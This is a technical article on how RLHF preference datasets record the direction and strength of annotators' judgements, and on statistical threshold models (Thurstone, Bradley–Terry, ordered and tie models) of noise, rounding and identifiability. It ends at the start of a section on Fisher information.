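# Discrete preference labels and continuous preference strength: noise, rounding and the number of categories

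## How preference strength is collected and recorded

Developers of AI chat systems train them partly on human comparisons. In a pairwise comparison, a person called an annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it, then records which response is better. The record is a label from a short list, such as "Response 1 is better" or an integer like +2. Preference strength is how much better a person judges one response to be than another. Many models of human judgement treat it as a continuous quantity that random noise alters before the person answers. In these models, the label is a rounded version of the noisy quantity. How much information the rounding loses depends on how many answers the scale allows, how noisy the judgements are, and how developers use the labels.

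Developers collect comparisons mainly to train a reward model, a second AI model that scores responses to prompts in imitation of the annotators' judgements. The developer then adjusts the chat system towards responses that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward gap is the difference between the scores of the two responses in a comparison.

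Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, traces the standard link between scores and choices to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. In their model, the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the reward gap:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1.2 points more than B, then e^−1.2 is about 0.30 and the probability is 1/1.30, or about 77%. A gap of zero gives 50%. Adding five points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

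Binary labels, which record only the direction of a preference, are enough to train a reward model. The reward gap between two responses is still a continuous number, and later training treats it as one. Annotators don't report this number, which depends on the pattern of their choices over many comparisons and on the shape of the formula relating rewards to choices.

Recording the strength of preferences as well as their direction can change the result of a comparison. An update to a chat system might make six answers in ten slightly tidier but put a serious factual error into the other four. Annotators who record only direction will favour the update by 60 to 40, but if they also record strength, their average rating will probably be against it.

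The strength of a preference also bears on how far to trust its direction. *Llama 2* (2023), which describes a family of chat models from Meta, reports how often the helpfulness reward model picked the same response as the annotators. The model and annotators agreed on 80.7% of comparisons where annotators rated their choice "significantly better", 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for the lowest level. Chance agreement would be 50%. Meta's researchers attribute the decline to annotators' subjectivity and reliance on nuanced details, and add that annotators agree with one another more on distinct pairs than on similar ones. The figures don't separate the effect of noisy labels from that of a reward model too weak to detect small differences, but in either case the strength level carried information that the direction alone did not.

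*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, reports that in one graded dataset, HelpSteer3, binary labels already captured most of the information needed to recover the annotators' aggregated preference, and scores added only a modest amount. The survey qualifies this finding, saying that binary comparisons are enough for a general direction of preference but more specific objectives need richer feedback.

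### The recording formats

The simplest format records which of two responses a person judged better, as one bit. Some interfaces also allow a tie, as in the early version of Chatbot Arena that Lambert shows. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors talk to two AI models and vote for the one they prefer. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports around 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024.

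Developers who pay their annotators often also ask how strong each preference is. Meta used four levels of strength for Llama 2 and again in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), where it renamed the lowest. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describe two open NVIDIA datasets that record strength as integer codes.

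| Format | Options | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | Response 1 is better; Response 2 is better | 2 |
| Choice with a tie | Response 1 is better; tie; Response 2 is better | 3 |
| Five points with a tie, in Lambert | A much better; A better; tie; B better; B much better | 5 |
| *Llama 2* | A choice of response, then "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/ unsure" | 8 |
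| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | A choice of response, then "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better" | 8 |
| HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 preference labels | −3 "Response 1 is much better than Response 2"; −2 "better"; −1 "slightly better"; 1, 2 and 3 the same for Response 2; −100 "Neither response is valid" | 6, plus −100 |
| Continuous slider | Any position on a bar between the two responses | As many as the software stores |

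Take two responses that an annotator can barely separate. With a binary choice the annotator must pick one, and the resulting record is identical to the record of an overwhelming preference. A tie option offers a way out. It also offers somewhere to put pairs that are hard to judge, or that the annotator has not read closely, and people will differ over how small a difference must be before it counts as a tie. (Ordered probit and ordered logit, two statistical models for graded labels, represent such limits as thresholds on a continuous scale.)

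Wang, Bukharin and colleagues deliberately left out a tie option to reduce what they call "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and to make annotators look closer at small differences. Annotators could use −100 when both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless, but for an ordinary near-tie they had to choose −1 or 1. Under NVIDIA's guidelines for the dataset, "slightly better" is for minor differences and matters of personal preference, and annotators should prefer the shorter response when everything else is equal. A label of 1 on a near-tie may therefore reflect only a difference in length. The guidelines also prescribe "much better" whenever one answer is correct and the other is not, so the levels partly encode the kind of fault an annotator found, regardless of how strongly the annotator preferred one answer.

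Meta's annotators also had to choose one response over the other. For Llama 2, they could then rate the chosen response "negligibly better/ unsure", which covers both a small difference and doubt about the difference. The Llama 3 wording, "marginally better", omits "unsure", so an annotator who suspects a large difference but cannot tell which response is better has no suitable answer.

A slider has no named levels, so an annotator can record a near-tie by leaving the marker just off the middle. None of the datasets in the table uses one. The software still has to store the position as a number, and if it stores whole numbers from 0 to 100, the slider is a scale with 101 categories. Such a fine scale also makes an exact tie awkward to record, because the annotator must land on a single position.

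### What happens to the labels afterwards

According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on comparisons reduced to a chosen response and a rejected one. This reduction is called binarisation, and those who do it often also drop the weakest labels.

In their 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic recorded preferences on a scale that Lambert describes as having eight points and no tie. In a passage reproduced in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), they say they included a comparison only if the annotator's preference was "stronger than the weakest available", and treated all the comparisons in the dataset as binary and of equal weight. If the weakest preference means the point nearest the middle on each side, they kept six of the eight points and reduced them to two labels.

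For Llama 2, Meta's researchers converted each comparison to a chosen and a rejected response. They still used the recorded preference strength through a margin, a number in the training loss that was larger for pairs with a stronger preference.

Llama 3 is the case critics cite most directly. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's training treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same and discarded the other levels. Meta's own account supports this in substance, although it does not describe the two levels as merged. Meta used only comparisons with those two labels, and discarded "samples with similar responses", both for the reward model and for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the chat model on comparisons without a reward model in between. Meta also removed the margin from the reward model's loss because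 it saw diminishing improvements after scaling up the data. Without a margin, nothing in that loss distinguishes "significantly better" from "better", so for the reward model Meta discarded four of the eight possible answers and reduced the other four to two.

Liu and colleagues object that dropping near-ties wastes comparisons that took annotators extra time, and that it may lose useful information. Meta's earlier accuracy figures support dropping them, because if a reward model can predict the direction of the weakest labels only 54.7% of the time, those directions may be mostly noise. Both points can be right. The direction of a near-tie may tell us very little, but people's difficulty in separating the two responses is evidence that the responses' scores should be close, and dropping the pair removes that evidence too.

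In NVIDIA's datasets, three to five annotators judge each pair, and the final label is an average. The researchers keep the three labels that agree most, discard the pair if those three span more than two points, and round the mean to the nearest integer. Annotators cannot choose zero, yet 22% of the HelpSteer2 pairs ended up with a zero. Labels of opposite sign can lie within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1, so every zero comes from three annotators who all answered "slightly better" but disagreed about which response was better. The researchers excluded these pairs from training as low-confidence preferences, which left 7,118 pairs. Rounding can also produce a level that nobody chose. For example, labels of 1, 1 and 3 have a mean of 1.67 and become a 2.

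HelpSteer3, which NVIDIA released in March 2025, also records preference strength. It has 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, with the same codes and the same averaging. The researchers published the zeros this time but again did not train the reward model on them. Two companies supplied the annotators. Labels cluster near −2 and 2 in the three subsets from Scale AI, and near 0 in the multilingual subset from Translated. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar responses. The data cannot separate the two explanations, so a "2" may not represent the same amount of preference in every subset.

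HelpSteer3 is atypical. According to the 2026 survey, most large-scale training still relies mainly on binary labels, and researchers usually discard ties or map them to a neutral value. Lambert writes that very few open models come with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it, so outsiders cannot tell what most companies record.

Preference strength is hard to recover if it was not recorded when the preferences were collected, and datasets typically mark only which of two responses was preferred. In *LRHP*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) worked with 849,000 comparisons from nine datasets. To obtain strengths, they labelled 3,200 pairs (less than 0.4% of the collection) by hand on a four-point scale modelled on Llama 2's. They then trained a model on 3,000 of those pairs and used it to predict strength for other pairs.

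### Strength, confidence and population share

A "strong preference" can mean that one person judges a response to be much better, that the person is sure which response is better, or that a large share of people prefer it. These three quantities can differ, even in ordinary cases.

If two responses are identical except that one misspells a word, nearly everyone will prefer the clean version and be sure of the choice, although it is hardly any better. When two poems are in very different styles, half the readers may strongly prefer the first and the other half the second, so the population share is 50% even though individual preferences are strong. An annotator comparing two conflicting answers to a tax question may know that one must be badly wrong, and therefore that the difference in quality is large, but have almost no idea which is better.

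The Bradley–Terry model uses the probability that one response is preferred to another. This can be the share of people who prefer the response, or how often one person would choose it if asked repeatedly, but it does not measure how much better anyone judges the response to be. If 77 people in 100 prefer a response, the model fits a reward gap of 1.2 whether they prefer it mildly or strongly. If two responses differ only by a misspelling and 99 people in 100 prefer the correctly spelled one, the gap is about 4.6, almost four times as large, even though the difference hardly matters to any of them. The model recovers preference strength correctly only where people disagree less about pairs that differ more in quality.

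Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population think the response is better. Under that instruction, a pair that differs only by a misspelling calls for the strongest label, because almost everyone would agree on which response is better. NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer2 call for "slightly better" when there is a minor difference in clarity. Two careful annotators who have the same opinion of a pair but follow different instructions could therefore give it labels from different ends of the scale.

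Averaging also mixes how strongly annotators prefer a response with how many of them prefer it. A zero in HelpSteer2 or HelpSteer3 records a divided vote among people with weak preferences, which is different from one person judging two responses equally good. Strong disagreement mostly disappears from the data. If three annotators label the two poems −3, 3 and 3, the researchers drop the pair because the labels are too far apart. If five annotators label them −3, −3, 3, 3 and 3, the researchers keep only the three matching labels, and the pair enters the dataset as a unanimous 3.

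Confidence is the easiest of these quantities to ask about separately, because it takes only one more question. The 2026 survey lists MultiPref (2024) as a dataset that records it. Llama 2 annotators, by contrast, chose the same label, "negligibly better/ unsure", whether they were sure the responses were nearly equal or had no idea which was better.

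## A continuous judgement cut into categories

In the threshold model, a pair of responses has a true preference strength d, which is positive if response A is better and negative if response B is. When an annotator judges the pair, random noise raises or lowers this value to produce the latent judgement z, a continuous number that nobody records. Thresholds divide the range of possible judgements into intervals, one for each label, and the annotator reports the label of the interval that contains z.

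For a scale with J labels, numbered from lowest to highest:

$$z = d + s\,\varepsilon, \qquad \text{label} = j \ \text{ if } \ c_{j-1} < z \le c_j$$

Here ε is a random draw from a distribution centred on zero, s sets the size of the noise, and c_1 to c_{J−1} are the thresholds in increasing order. The lowest interval has no lower limit (c_0 = −∞) and the highest has no upper limit (c_J = +∞).

The probability of each label follows by subtraction. The annotator reports label j or a lower one exactly when z ≤ c_j, which means when ε ≤ (c_j − d)/s. If F(x) is the probability that ε is at most x, label j or lower has probability F((c_j − d)/s). Taking away the probability of label j − 1 or lower leaves the probability of label j itself:

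$$P(j) = F\!\left(\frac{c_j - d}{s}\right) - F\!\left(\frac{c_{j-1} - d}{s}\right)$$

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) give this formula for preference labels that record both direction and strength. With Gaussian noise, F is Φ, the cumulative distribution function of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model is the ordered probit. With logistic noise, F is the function σ from the Bradley–Terry formula, and the model is the ordered logit. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replace d with a reward model's reward gap and learn the thresholds during training.

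### Spread on one scale, flips on another

Suppose the true strength is 1.2, the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the scale runs from −3 to +3 with thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5. The annotator in effect rounds z to the nearest whole number. The label +2 covers judgements between 1.5 and 2.5, so its probability is Φ(1.3) − Φ(0.3), or 0.903 − 0.618 = 0.285.

| Label | Latent judgement | Gaussian noise | Logistic noise, same standard deviation |
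|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | above 2.5 | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| +2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 28.5% | 28.1% |
| +1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 37.6% | 41.3% |
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.7% | 17.6% |
| −1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| −2 | −2.5 to −1.5 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| −3 | below −2.5 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The integer nearest to the true strength is +1, but with Gaussian noise, an annotator who judged this pair independently 100 times would report +1 only about 38 times.

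If the same annotator has only two answers, separated by a threshold at zero, they choose response B whenever the latent judgement falls below zero, which happens with probability Φ(−1.2), or 11.5% of the time. On the seven-point scale, the same noise appears mainly as spread among neighbouring labels, and only 4.5% of labels favour B. With two categories, it can only flip the label from one response to the other. The extra 7 percentage points come from judgements between −0.5 and 0, which the seven-point scale records as ties.

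A scale can therefore have many levels and still produce as many flips as a binary choice. NVIDIA's HelpSteer scale has six levels but no zero, so it must have a threshold in the middle. If that threshold is at zero and the others stay at ±1.5 and ±2.5, then 11.5% of labels for this pair favour B, almost all of them −1. Most of the uncertainty about direction is then in the labels −1 and +1, which helps explain why developers so often discard the weakest labels.

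### One threshold at zero

With a single threshold at zero, the annotator prefers A with probability 1 − F(−d/s). Gaussian and logistic noise are both symmetric about zero, so this probability equals F(d/s). With Gaussian noise, this is Thurstone's model. With logistic noise and s = 1, it is the Bradley–Terry model.

The Gaussian version dates from 1927, when Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out a way to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. He started from the observation that people give different answers about the same pair on different occasions, and concluded that the impression a specimen makes on an observer fluctuates. In his theory each specimen has a typical impression and a spread around it, and the observer compares two momentary impressions. The noise in the comparison is therefore the difference between two noises,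 with standard deviation

$$s = \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2r\,s_A s_B}$$

where s_A and s_B are the two spreads and r is the correlation between the fluctuations. An observer in a generous mood overrates both specimens, which makes r positive and reduces the noise in the comparison. Contrast has the opposite effect: an unusually fine specimen makes the other look worse, and r is negative. Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, has equal spreads and no correlation, so s is √2 times the spread of either specimen. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, use this version and set the variance of each item's noise to 0.5. The difference then has a variance of 1, as in the running example.

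For a single observer, Thurstone defined the scale as whatever spacing of the specimens made the noise Gaussian, so the noise was Gaussian by definition. He did assume Gaussian noise when he pooled judgements from a group of people who each saw a pair once. He thought this assumption was safe provided the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Two poems that divide readers into opposed camps break that condition, because the distribution of judgements then has two peaks.

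Logistic noise also has a derivation from two separate impressions. Khorasani and colleagues give each response independent noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^−x). If the noise on A is u, A wins when the noise on B is below u + d. Averaging that probability over all values of u, and substituting v = e^−u, gives the Bradley–Terry formula:

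$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-u}\,e^{-e^{-u}}\,e^{-e^{-(u+d)}}\,du = \int_0^\infty e^{-v(1+e^{-d})}\,dv = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

For a strength of 1.2, this formula gives 77%, against 88.5% in the running example. Most of the difference comes from the units. The logistic noise in the Bradley–Terry model has a standard deviation of about 1.81, and if it is rescaled to 1, the formula gives 89.8%. Without rescaling, a Bradley–Terry reward gap of about 2.04 gives the same 88.5% as the running example. In *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, Varin and Firth (2024) regard the fits of the Bradley–Terry and Gaussian models as essentially equivalent and choose the Gaussian one because its mathematics is easier.

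Only d/s, the ratio of strength to noise, affects a binary choice. A strength of 2.4 with noise of 2 gives the same 88.5% as a strength of 1.2 with noise of 1, so setting the noise to 1 is a choice of unit unless something else fixes the scale. This limits models that try to learn how noisy each response is. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a Gaussian model in which every response has its own mean and standard deviation, and proves that comparisons alone cannot determine both. It proposes adding labels on single responses, which show how often a response's quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds.

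### Ties and further levels

In Thurstone's model, the observer chooses A whenever the difference is positive, however small, and may not answer "equal". Thurstone conceded that this rule was probably not quite correct for very small differences, but he ignored the effect. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments*, a dissertation in Virginia Tech's library, argues that judges often have no real preference. Some methods nevertheless prohibited ties, while others ignored them or divided them between the two items.

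Glenn and David (1960) added a band around zero to Thurstone's model. When the latent judgement lies between −c and c, the judge declares a tie. Rao and Kupper (1967) did the same for the Bradley–Terry model. In both versions, with s = 1,

$$P(A) = F(d - c), \qquad P(B) = F(-d - c), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B)$$

The band can be interpreted in more than one way. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) lists a limit of discernibility, below which people cannot tell two options apart, as a cause of inconsistency distinct from noise. An annotator might also see a small difference clearly but consider it too trivial to report. Both interpretations give the same equations, so we can't tell from a fitted value of c which is correct.

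Agresti (1992) extended the method from ties to any number of ordered answers. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reviews the resulting models and notes that the thresholds must be symmetric about zero, because swapping A and B should only reverse the label's sign. In practice the order of presentation can matter, so Varin and Firth add a constant to the latent judgement for the item in first position. A constant of 0.2 makes the first of two equally good items win 58% of the time. In the running example, annotators would then choose the better response 91.9% of the time when it came first and 84.1% when it came second.

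The ordered model for graded comparisons was therefore more than thirty years old when Afsharrad and colleagues applied it to reward models. They describe their method as the first principled framework for training reward models on graded labels, and its novelty is in that application.

Cattelan fits the three-answer Gaussian model to the choices of 303 students in Vienna, who compared six universities in pairs as places to spend a semester abroad. The estimated tie threshold is 0.153. For London against Paris, the model predicts 61% for London, 28% for Paris and 11% with no preference, close to the students' actual 61%, 30% and 9%. The fit is much worse for some other pairs. Milan and Barcelona have similar estimated scores, as do St. Gallen and Barcelona, and the model predicts about 12% ties for both pairs from the published estimates. But 22% of students had no preference between Milan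 and Barcelona, and only 8% had none between St. Gallen and Barcelona. A single threshold for every pair is too simple for these data, and some models let the thresholds depend on the items compared.

### Models without a latent judgement

Adjacent-categories models describe the same labels without supposing that anyone cuts up a continuous judgement. They start with the odds between each label and its neighbour:

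$$\log\frac{P(j+1)}{P(j)} = a_j + b\,d$$

Here a_j measures the relative popularity of the two labels, and b measures how quickly the odds shift as the difference in strength grows. Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2026), in *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences*, use a model of this family for separate ratings of several attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. They criticise latent-variable models for obscuring how dependence between hidden values becomes dependence between recorded ratings. Cattelan also finds the adjacent form easier to interpret, because its odds refer to particular labels rather than groups of labels.

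With two labels the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. With three it gives the tie model that Davidson published in 1970. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, write it with a positive strength α for each item, which is e raised to the item's Bradley–Terry score:

$$P(A) : P(B) : P(\text{tie}) = \alpha_A : \alpha_B : \delta\sqrt{\alpha_A\alpha_B}$$

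The parameter δ sets how common ties are. Two equally strong items tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), and ties become less likely as the difference in strength grows. Fitting the model is simple because it requires only each item's wins plus half its ties, and the overall number of ties. If every item meets every other equally often, the estimated strengths rank the items in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie.

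Davidson's model and the threshold model differ in which votes become ties. In Davidson's model, the split among people who express a preference stays at the Bradley–Terry value. In the threshold model, ties replace the judgements closest to zero, which include a large share of the flips. In the running example, a forced choice splits 88.5% to 11.5%, and 19.7% of annotators would use a tie option. The threshold model predicts 76% for A and 4% for B, while Davidson's model predicts 71% and 9%. With δ chosen to match those ties, Davidson's model also predicts ties for 28% of judgements on two equally good responses, against 38% for the threshold model. Giving a tie option to a random half of annotators would therefore test the two models against each other.

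Chen and colleagues show that a formula like Davidson's can also arise when annotators don't compare the items. If two items receive independent pass or fail ratings, the probabilities that the first does better, the second does better, or they tie take Davidson's form, except that δ varies from pair to pair and is never below 2. Equally strong items then tie at least half the time, because there are only two possible ratings. A good fit to Davidson's formula is therefore weak evidence about how annotators reached their judgements.

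### Judgement noise, scale use and lapses

Two annotators may give the same pair different labels because their latent judgements differ, because they place their thresholds differently, or because one of them wasn't paying attention. These causes appear in different parts of the equations.

The standard deviation of the judgement noise is s. If s doubles to 2 in the running example, flips rise from 11.5% to 27.4%, and the graded labels spread further in both directions. It combines one person's inconsistency with disagreement between people. Simpson and Gurevych argue that the disagreement is not random, since it depends on what each person likes. They give every user a separate strength for each item, made up of a consensus value and a personal deviation. In such a model d varies between annotators, and s covers only the remaining noise.

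To account for differences in how annotators use the scale, the model gives each annotator a separate thresholds, so c_j becomes c_{j,a}. Someone with thresholds at ±0.25, ±0.75 and ±1.25 would label the running pair +3 in 48% of cases instead of 9.7%, without seeing any larger difference between the responses. In a binary choice with the threshold at zero, this annotator would behave like everyone else. Simpson and Gurevych cite the same problem with ratings of single items, where one person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3, as a reason to collect pairwise choices. Cattelan describes measuring scale use by the probability that a person would choose each label for two equal items, which depends only on the thresholds. For the running scale, these probabilities are 38% for 0 and 24% each for +1 and −1.

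Researchers can't separate scale use from noise using the labels for a single pair. An annotator with thresholds half as far from zero gives the same distribution of labels as one who uses the original thresholds, sees a difference of 2.4 and has noise of 2. Khorasani and colleagues similarly point out that if the spacing of the thresholds can vary freely from prompt to prompt, it can absorb changes in the size of the noise. To separate the two, researchers have to assume that something stays constant, such as each annotator's thresholds across pairs.

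A lapse bypasses the latent judgement altogether. If an annotator lapses with probability λ and then picks label j with probability g_j, whatever the responses are like, the probability of a recorded label becomes

$$P_{\text{recorded}}(j) = (1-\lambda)\,P(j) + \lambda\,g_j$$

Suppose 5% of labels are lapses, where an inattentive annotator picks at random. Binary flips in the running example rise from 11.5% to 13.4%, but slightly larger judgement noise, with a standard deviation of about 1.08, would produce the same increase. Lapses are easier to detect with graded labels. The label −3, which judgement noise produces about once in 10,000 judgements, now appears about once in 140. With binary labels, lapses are easiest to detect in pairs with a very strong preference, where judgement noise almost never causes a flip but random lapses still assign 2.5% of labels to the worse response. The two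 causes also need different treatment, because larger noise reduces the predicted reliability of every label and affects close pairs most, while a lapse is equally likely however obvious the answer.

### Rounding error and the ends of the scale

Rounding also introduces an error, equal to the reported integer minus the latent judgement. Away from the ends of the running scale, this error is never larger than 0.5. Once the thresholds are fixed, the judgement determines the error completely. A judgement of 1.4 always becomes +1, an error of −0.4, and a judgement of 1.6 always becomes +2, an error of +0.4. Averaging enough labels would remove an error that was independent of the judgement, but repeated labels can reduce the rounding error only if the latent judgement changes between them.

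Without judgement noise, every label for the running pair would be +1, so a thousand labels would average 1 instead of the true strength of 1.2. With a noise standard deviation of 0.2, the average is about 1.07. With a standard deviation of 1, it is 1.19, because the noise moves judgements across several thresholds in proportions that depend on the true strength. Judgement noise can therefore make an average of coarse labels more accurate. A model that treats rounding as an independent added error would not capture this benefit.

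At the ends of the scale the rounding error has no limit, because the highest label covers every judgement above the last threshold. For a second pair with a strength of 4, judged with the same noise, about 93% of the labels are +3 and 6% are +2. Their average is 2.93, below the true strength, and their standard deviation is about 0.3, even though the judgements still have a standard deviation of 1. A researcher who measured noise by the spread of the labels would wrongly conclude that people judge strong preferences more consistently, when the spread is smaller only because the scale has no label above +3. For a pair with a strength of 6, more than 99.9% of the labels are +3, and a still stronger preference would produce almost identical labels. A slider has the same limitation if annotators push the marker to the end for every preference beyond a certain strength.

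## What coarse labels can and cannot reveal

If two different sets of strengths, noise levels and thresholds give the same label probabilities, we cannot tell which set is correct, however many labels we collect. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the label probabilities allow only one value for it. Estimating an identifiable quantity can still require many labels, because each coarse label may carry very little information about it.

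### Which quantities the labels fix

A binary choice depends only on the ratio of strength to noise, so binary labels for one pair can reveal only that ratio, however many are collected. Researchers usually set the noise to 1 for every pair and treat the ratio as a strength. If the noise varies between pairs, that variation appears as differences in fitted strength. Suppose two answers to a tax question differ by 2.4 but are so hard to judge that the noise is 4. The fitted strength is 0.6, half that of the running pair, although the true difference is twice as large.

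Graded labels reveal more than binary choices because their thresholds work like marks on a ruler. Binary choices can't separate the running pair from one with a strength of 2.4 and noise of 2. On the running seven-level scale, however, the noisier pair gets +3 in 48% of labels, while the running pair gets it in 9.7%. This makes the two pairs easy to tell apart, provided annotators keep their thresholds in the same places for both.

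Even then, the absolute unit of strength remains undetermined, because doubling the strength, the noise and every threshold leaves all seven probabilities unchanged. A researcher can report strength in units of noise or of threshold spacing. The pair in the running example has a strength of 1.2 in both units only because the thresholds on its scale are one noise standard deviation apart. Using the spacing as a unit also assumes that the thresholds are evenly spaced. A researcher can't confirm this from one pair but can from several pairs with equal noise, because each spacing can then be estimated in units of noise.

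Differences in how annotators use the scale can also look like judgement noise. Suppose annotators lean towards the first response by different amounts, which shifts all of a person's thresholds up or down. If the shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.75 and judgement noise stays at 1, labels collected once from each annotator reflect a combined standard deviation of √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25. Binary flips rise from 11.5% to 16.9%, exactly as they would if everyone shared the same thresholds and judged less consistently. A researcher can tell the two explanations apart if each annotator labels several common pairs, because a person who leans towards the first response does so on every pair. One annotator's latent judgements on two pairs then have a correlation of 0.36, whereas pure judgement noise would give zero.

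Annotators can also differ in how far apart they place their thresholds. Suppose one annotator has noise of 1 and thresholds half as far from zero as on the running scale, while another has noise of 2 and the original thresholds. If two responses are equally good, both annotators have the same probability of giving each label, including a 20% probability of giving 0. On the running pair, the first annotator gives a negative label 7% of the time and the second 20%. The researcher can use this pair to tell them apart only because both judged the same difference. Had they labelled different pairs, the researcher could have explained the second annotator's labels equally well by halving the thresholds, the noise and all the strengths.

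Real datasets may not have enough overlap for this. Judging by the size of HelpSteer3, its annotators gave roughly 20 to 30 labels each on average, so any two of them will share few pairs unless the companies that supplied the annotators assigned pairs in batches. Cattelan describes models that need less data from each person. Some sort annotators into a few classes, each with its own thresholds and strengths. Others use the same strengths for everyone and let the thresholds depend on a person's characteristics plus a random term for that person.

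### Noise that differs between prompts

Some prompts are probably harder to judge than others, so it would be natural to give each prompt its own noise level. Khorasani and colleagues prove a theorem about when this is possible. In their model, comparison e has a preferred response x_e⁺, a rejected response x_e⁻ and a margin m_e, a known amount in reward units that depends on the recorded strength. Its comparison score is

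$$t_e = \frac{r(x_e^+) - r(x_e^-) - m_e}{q}$$

where r is the reward of a response and q is the noise, shared by all comparisons for the same prompt. If the noise is logistic and the two responses are fixed in advance, σ(t_e) is the probability that the latent judgement favours x_e⁺ by more than m_e.

By the theorem, the comparison scores determine q and every reward gap if and only if the margins m_e cannot all be written as differences h(x_e⁺) − h(x_e⁻), where h is a single function that assigns a number to each response.

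The proof is short. Suppose such numbers exist, and pick any positive a other than 1. Replace the noise q with aq and each reward r with ar + (1 − a)h. The numerator of the comparison score becomes

$$a\,[r(x_e^+) - r(x_e^-)] + (1-a)\,m_e - m_e = a\,[r(x_e^+) - r(x_e^-) - m_e]$$

and dividing by aq gives the original score. The noise has changed but the scores have not. In the other direction, if rewards r′ and noise q′ = aq give the same scores as r and q, then (r′ − ar)/(1 − a) is a set of numbers h that reproduces the margins.

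A single comparison always fails the condition, because h can be m_e for the preferred response and zero for the other. It gives one equation with two unknowns, the reward gap and the noise. For example, with a margin of 0.5, a gap of 1.2 with noise of 1 and a gap of 1.9 with noise of 2 both give a comparison score of 0.7.

A second comparison of the same two responses with a different margin distinguishes the two explanations. With a margin of 1.5, the first explanation gives a score of −0.3 and the second gives 0.2. If the score is 0.7 at a margin of 0.5 and −0.3 at a margin of 1.5, the noise must be (1.5 − 0.5)/(0.7 + 0.3) = 1. But when the two margins are nearly equal, a small error in the scores produces a large error in the noise estimate.

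Three responses to one prompt can also be enough to determine the noise. If annotators compare A with B, B with C, and A with C, the first two reward gaps add up to the third. Adding the first two comparison scores and subtracting the third therefore removes the rewards and leaves only the margins, divided by the noise. If the margins equal the labels and the labels are 1, 1 and 1, the result is −1/q, which gives the noise. If the labels are 1, 1 and 2, the margins cancel too and the result is zero. In this model, the noise therefore can't be determined from labels that add up exactly, even though one would hope for such labels from a careful annotator.

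Few prompts in NVIDIA's data meet the condition. After removing ties, Khorasani and colleagues counted 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2, of which 6,764 had a single pair of responses and none met the condition. HelpSteer3 had 22,756 prompts, and 12 met it. Eleven of those had the same pair with different recorded strengths, and one had a loop of comparisons. (These counts leave out one record in each dataset that compares a response with itself.)

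Even where the condition holds, the theorem starts from comparison scores, which nobody observes. Annotators supply labels, and estimating a score from labels takes repeated judgements or a further model. Khorasani and colleagues say that their margins are not the annotators' actual thresholds. If they were, many graded labels on one pair would be enough to estimate the scores, because the share of labels above each threshold would give a separate score.

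Their practical method instead pools all prompts and trains a small network to predict a noise level between 1/2 and 2 from each prompt's features. They report that this method produces better chat models, but don't claim that the network recovers annotators' noise. They also construct an example in which a prompt gets a higher fitted noise level only because its responses vary more in length.

The same paper tests whether strength labels predict agreement. The researchers held out one annotator's label for a HelpSteer3 pair and kept the case only if the remaining annotators agreed on direction. When the remaining labels had an average strength of 1.5 or less, the held-out annotator chose the same direction 96.35% of the time. Above 1.5, agreement was 100%. Khorasani and colleagues point out that either a larger reward gap or less noise would have this effect.

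NVIDIA's filter, which keeps only three labels within two points of each other, may also be enough to produce the perfect agreement. If two of the three are positive and average more than 1.5, the third can't be negative. The test used 7,165 held-out labels from 2,467 pairs, or just under three per pair, which suggests the labels had already been filtered.

### How much information a category keeps

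Fisher information is the usual measure of precision for identifiable quantities, and it reflects how quickly the label probabilities change as the true strength changes. If one label has information I, an unbiased estimate from N independent labels has a variance of at least 1/(NI), and standard methods come close to this limit when N is large.

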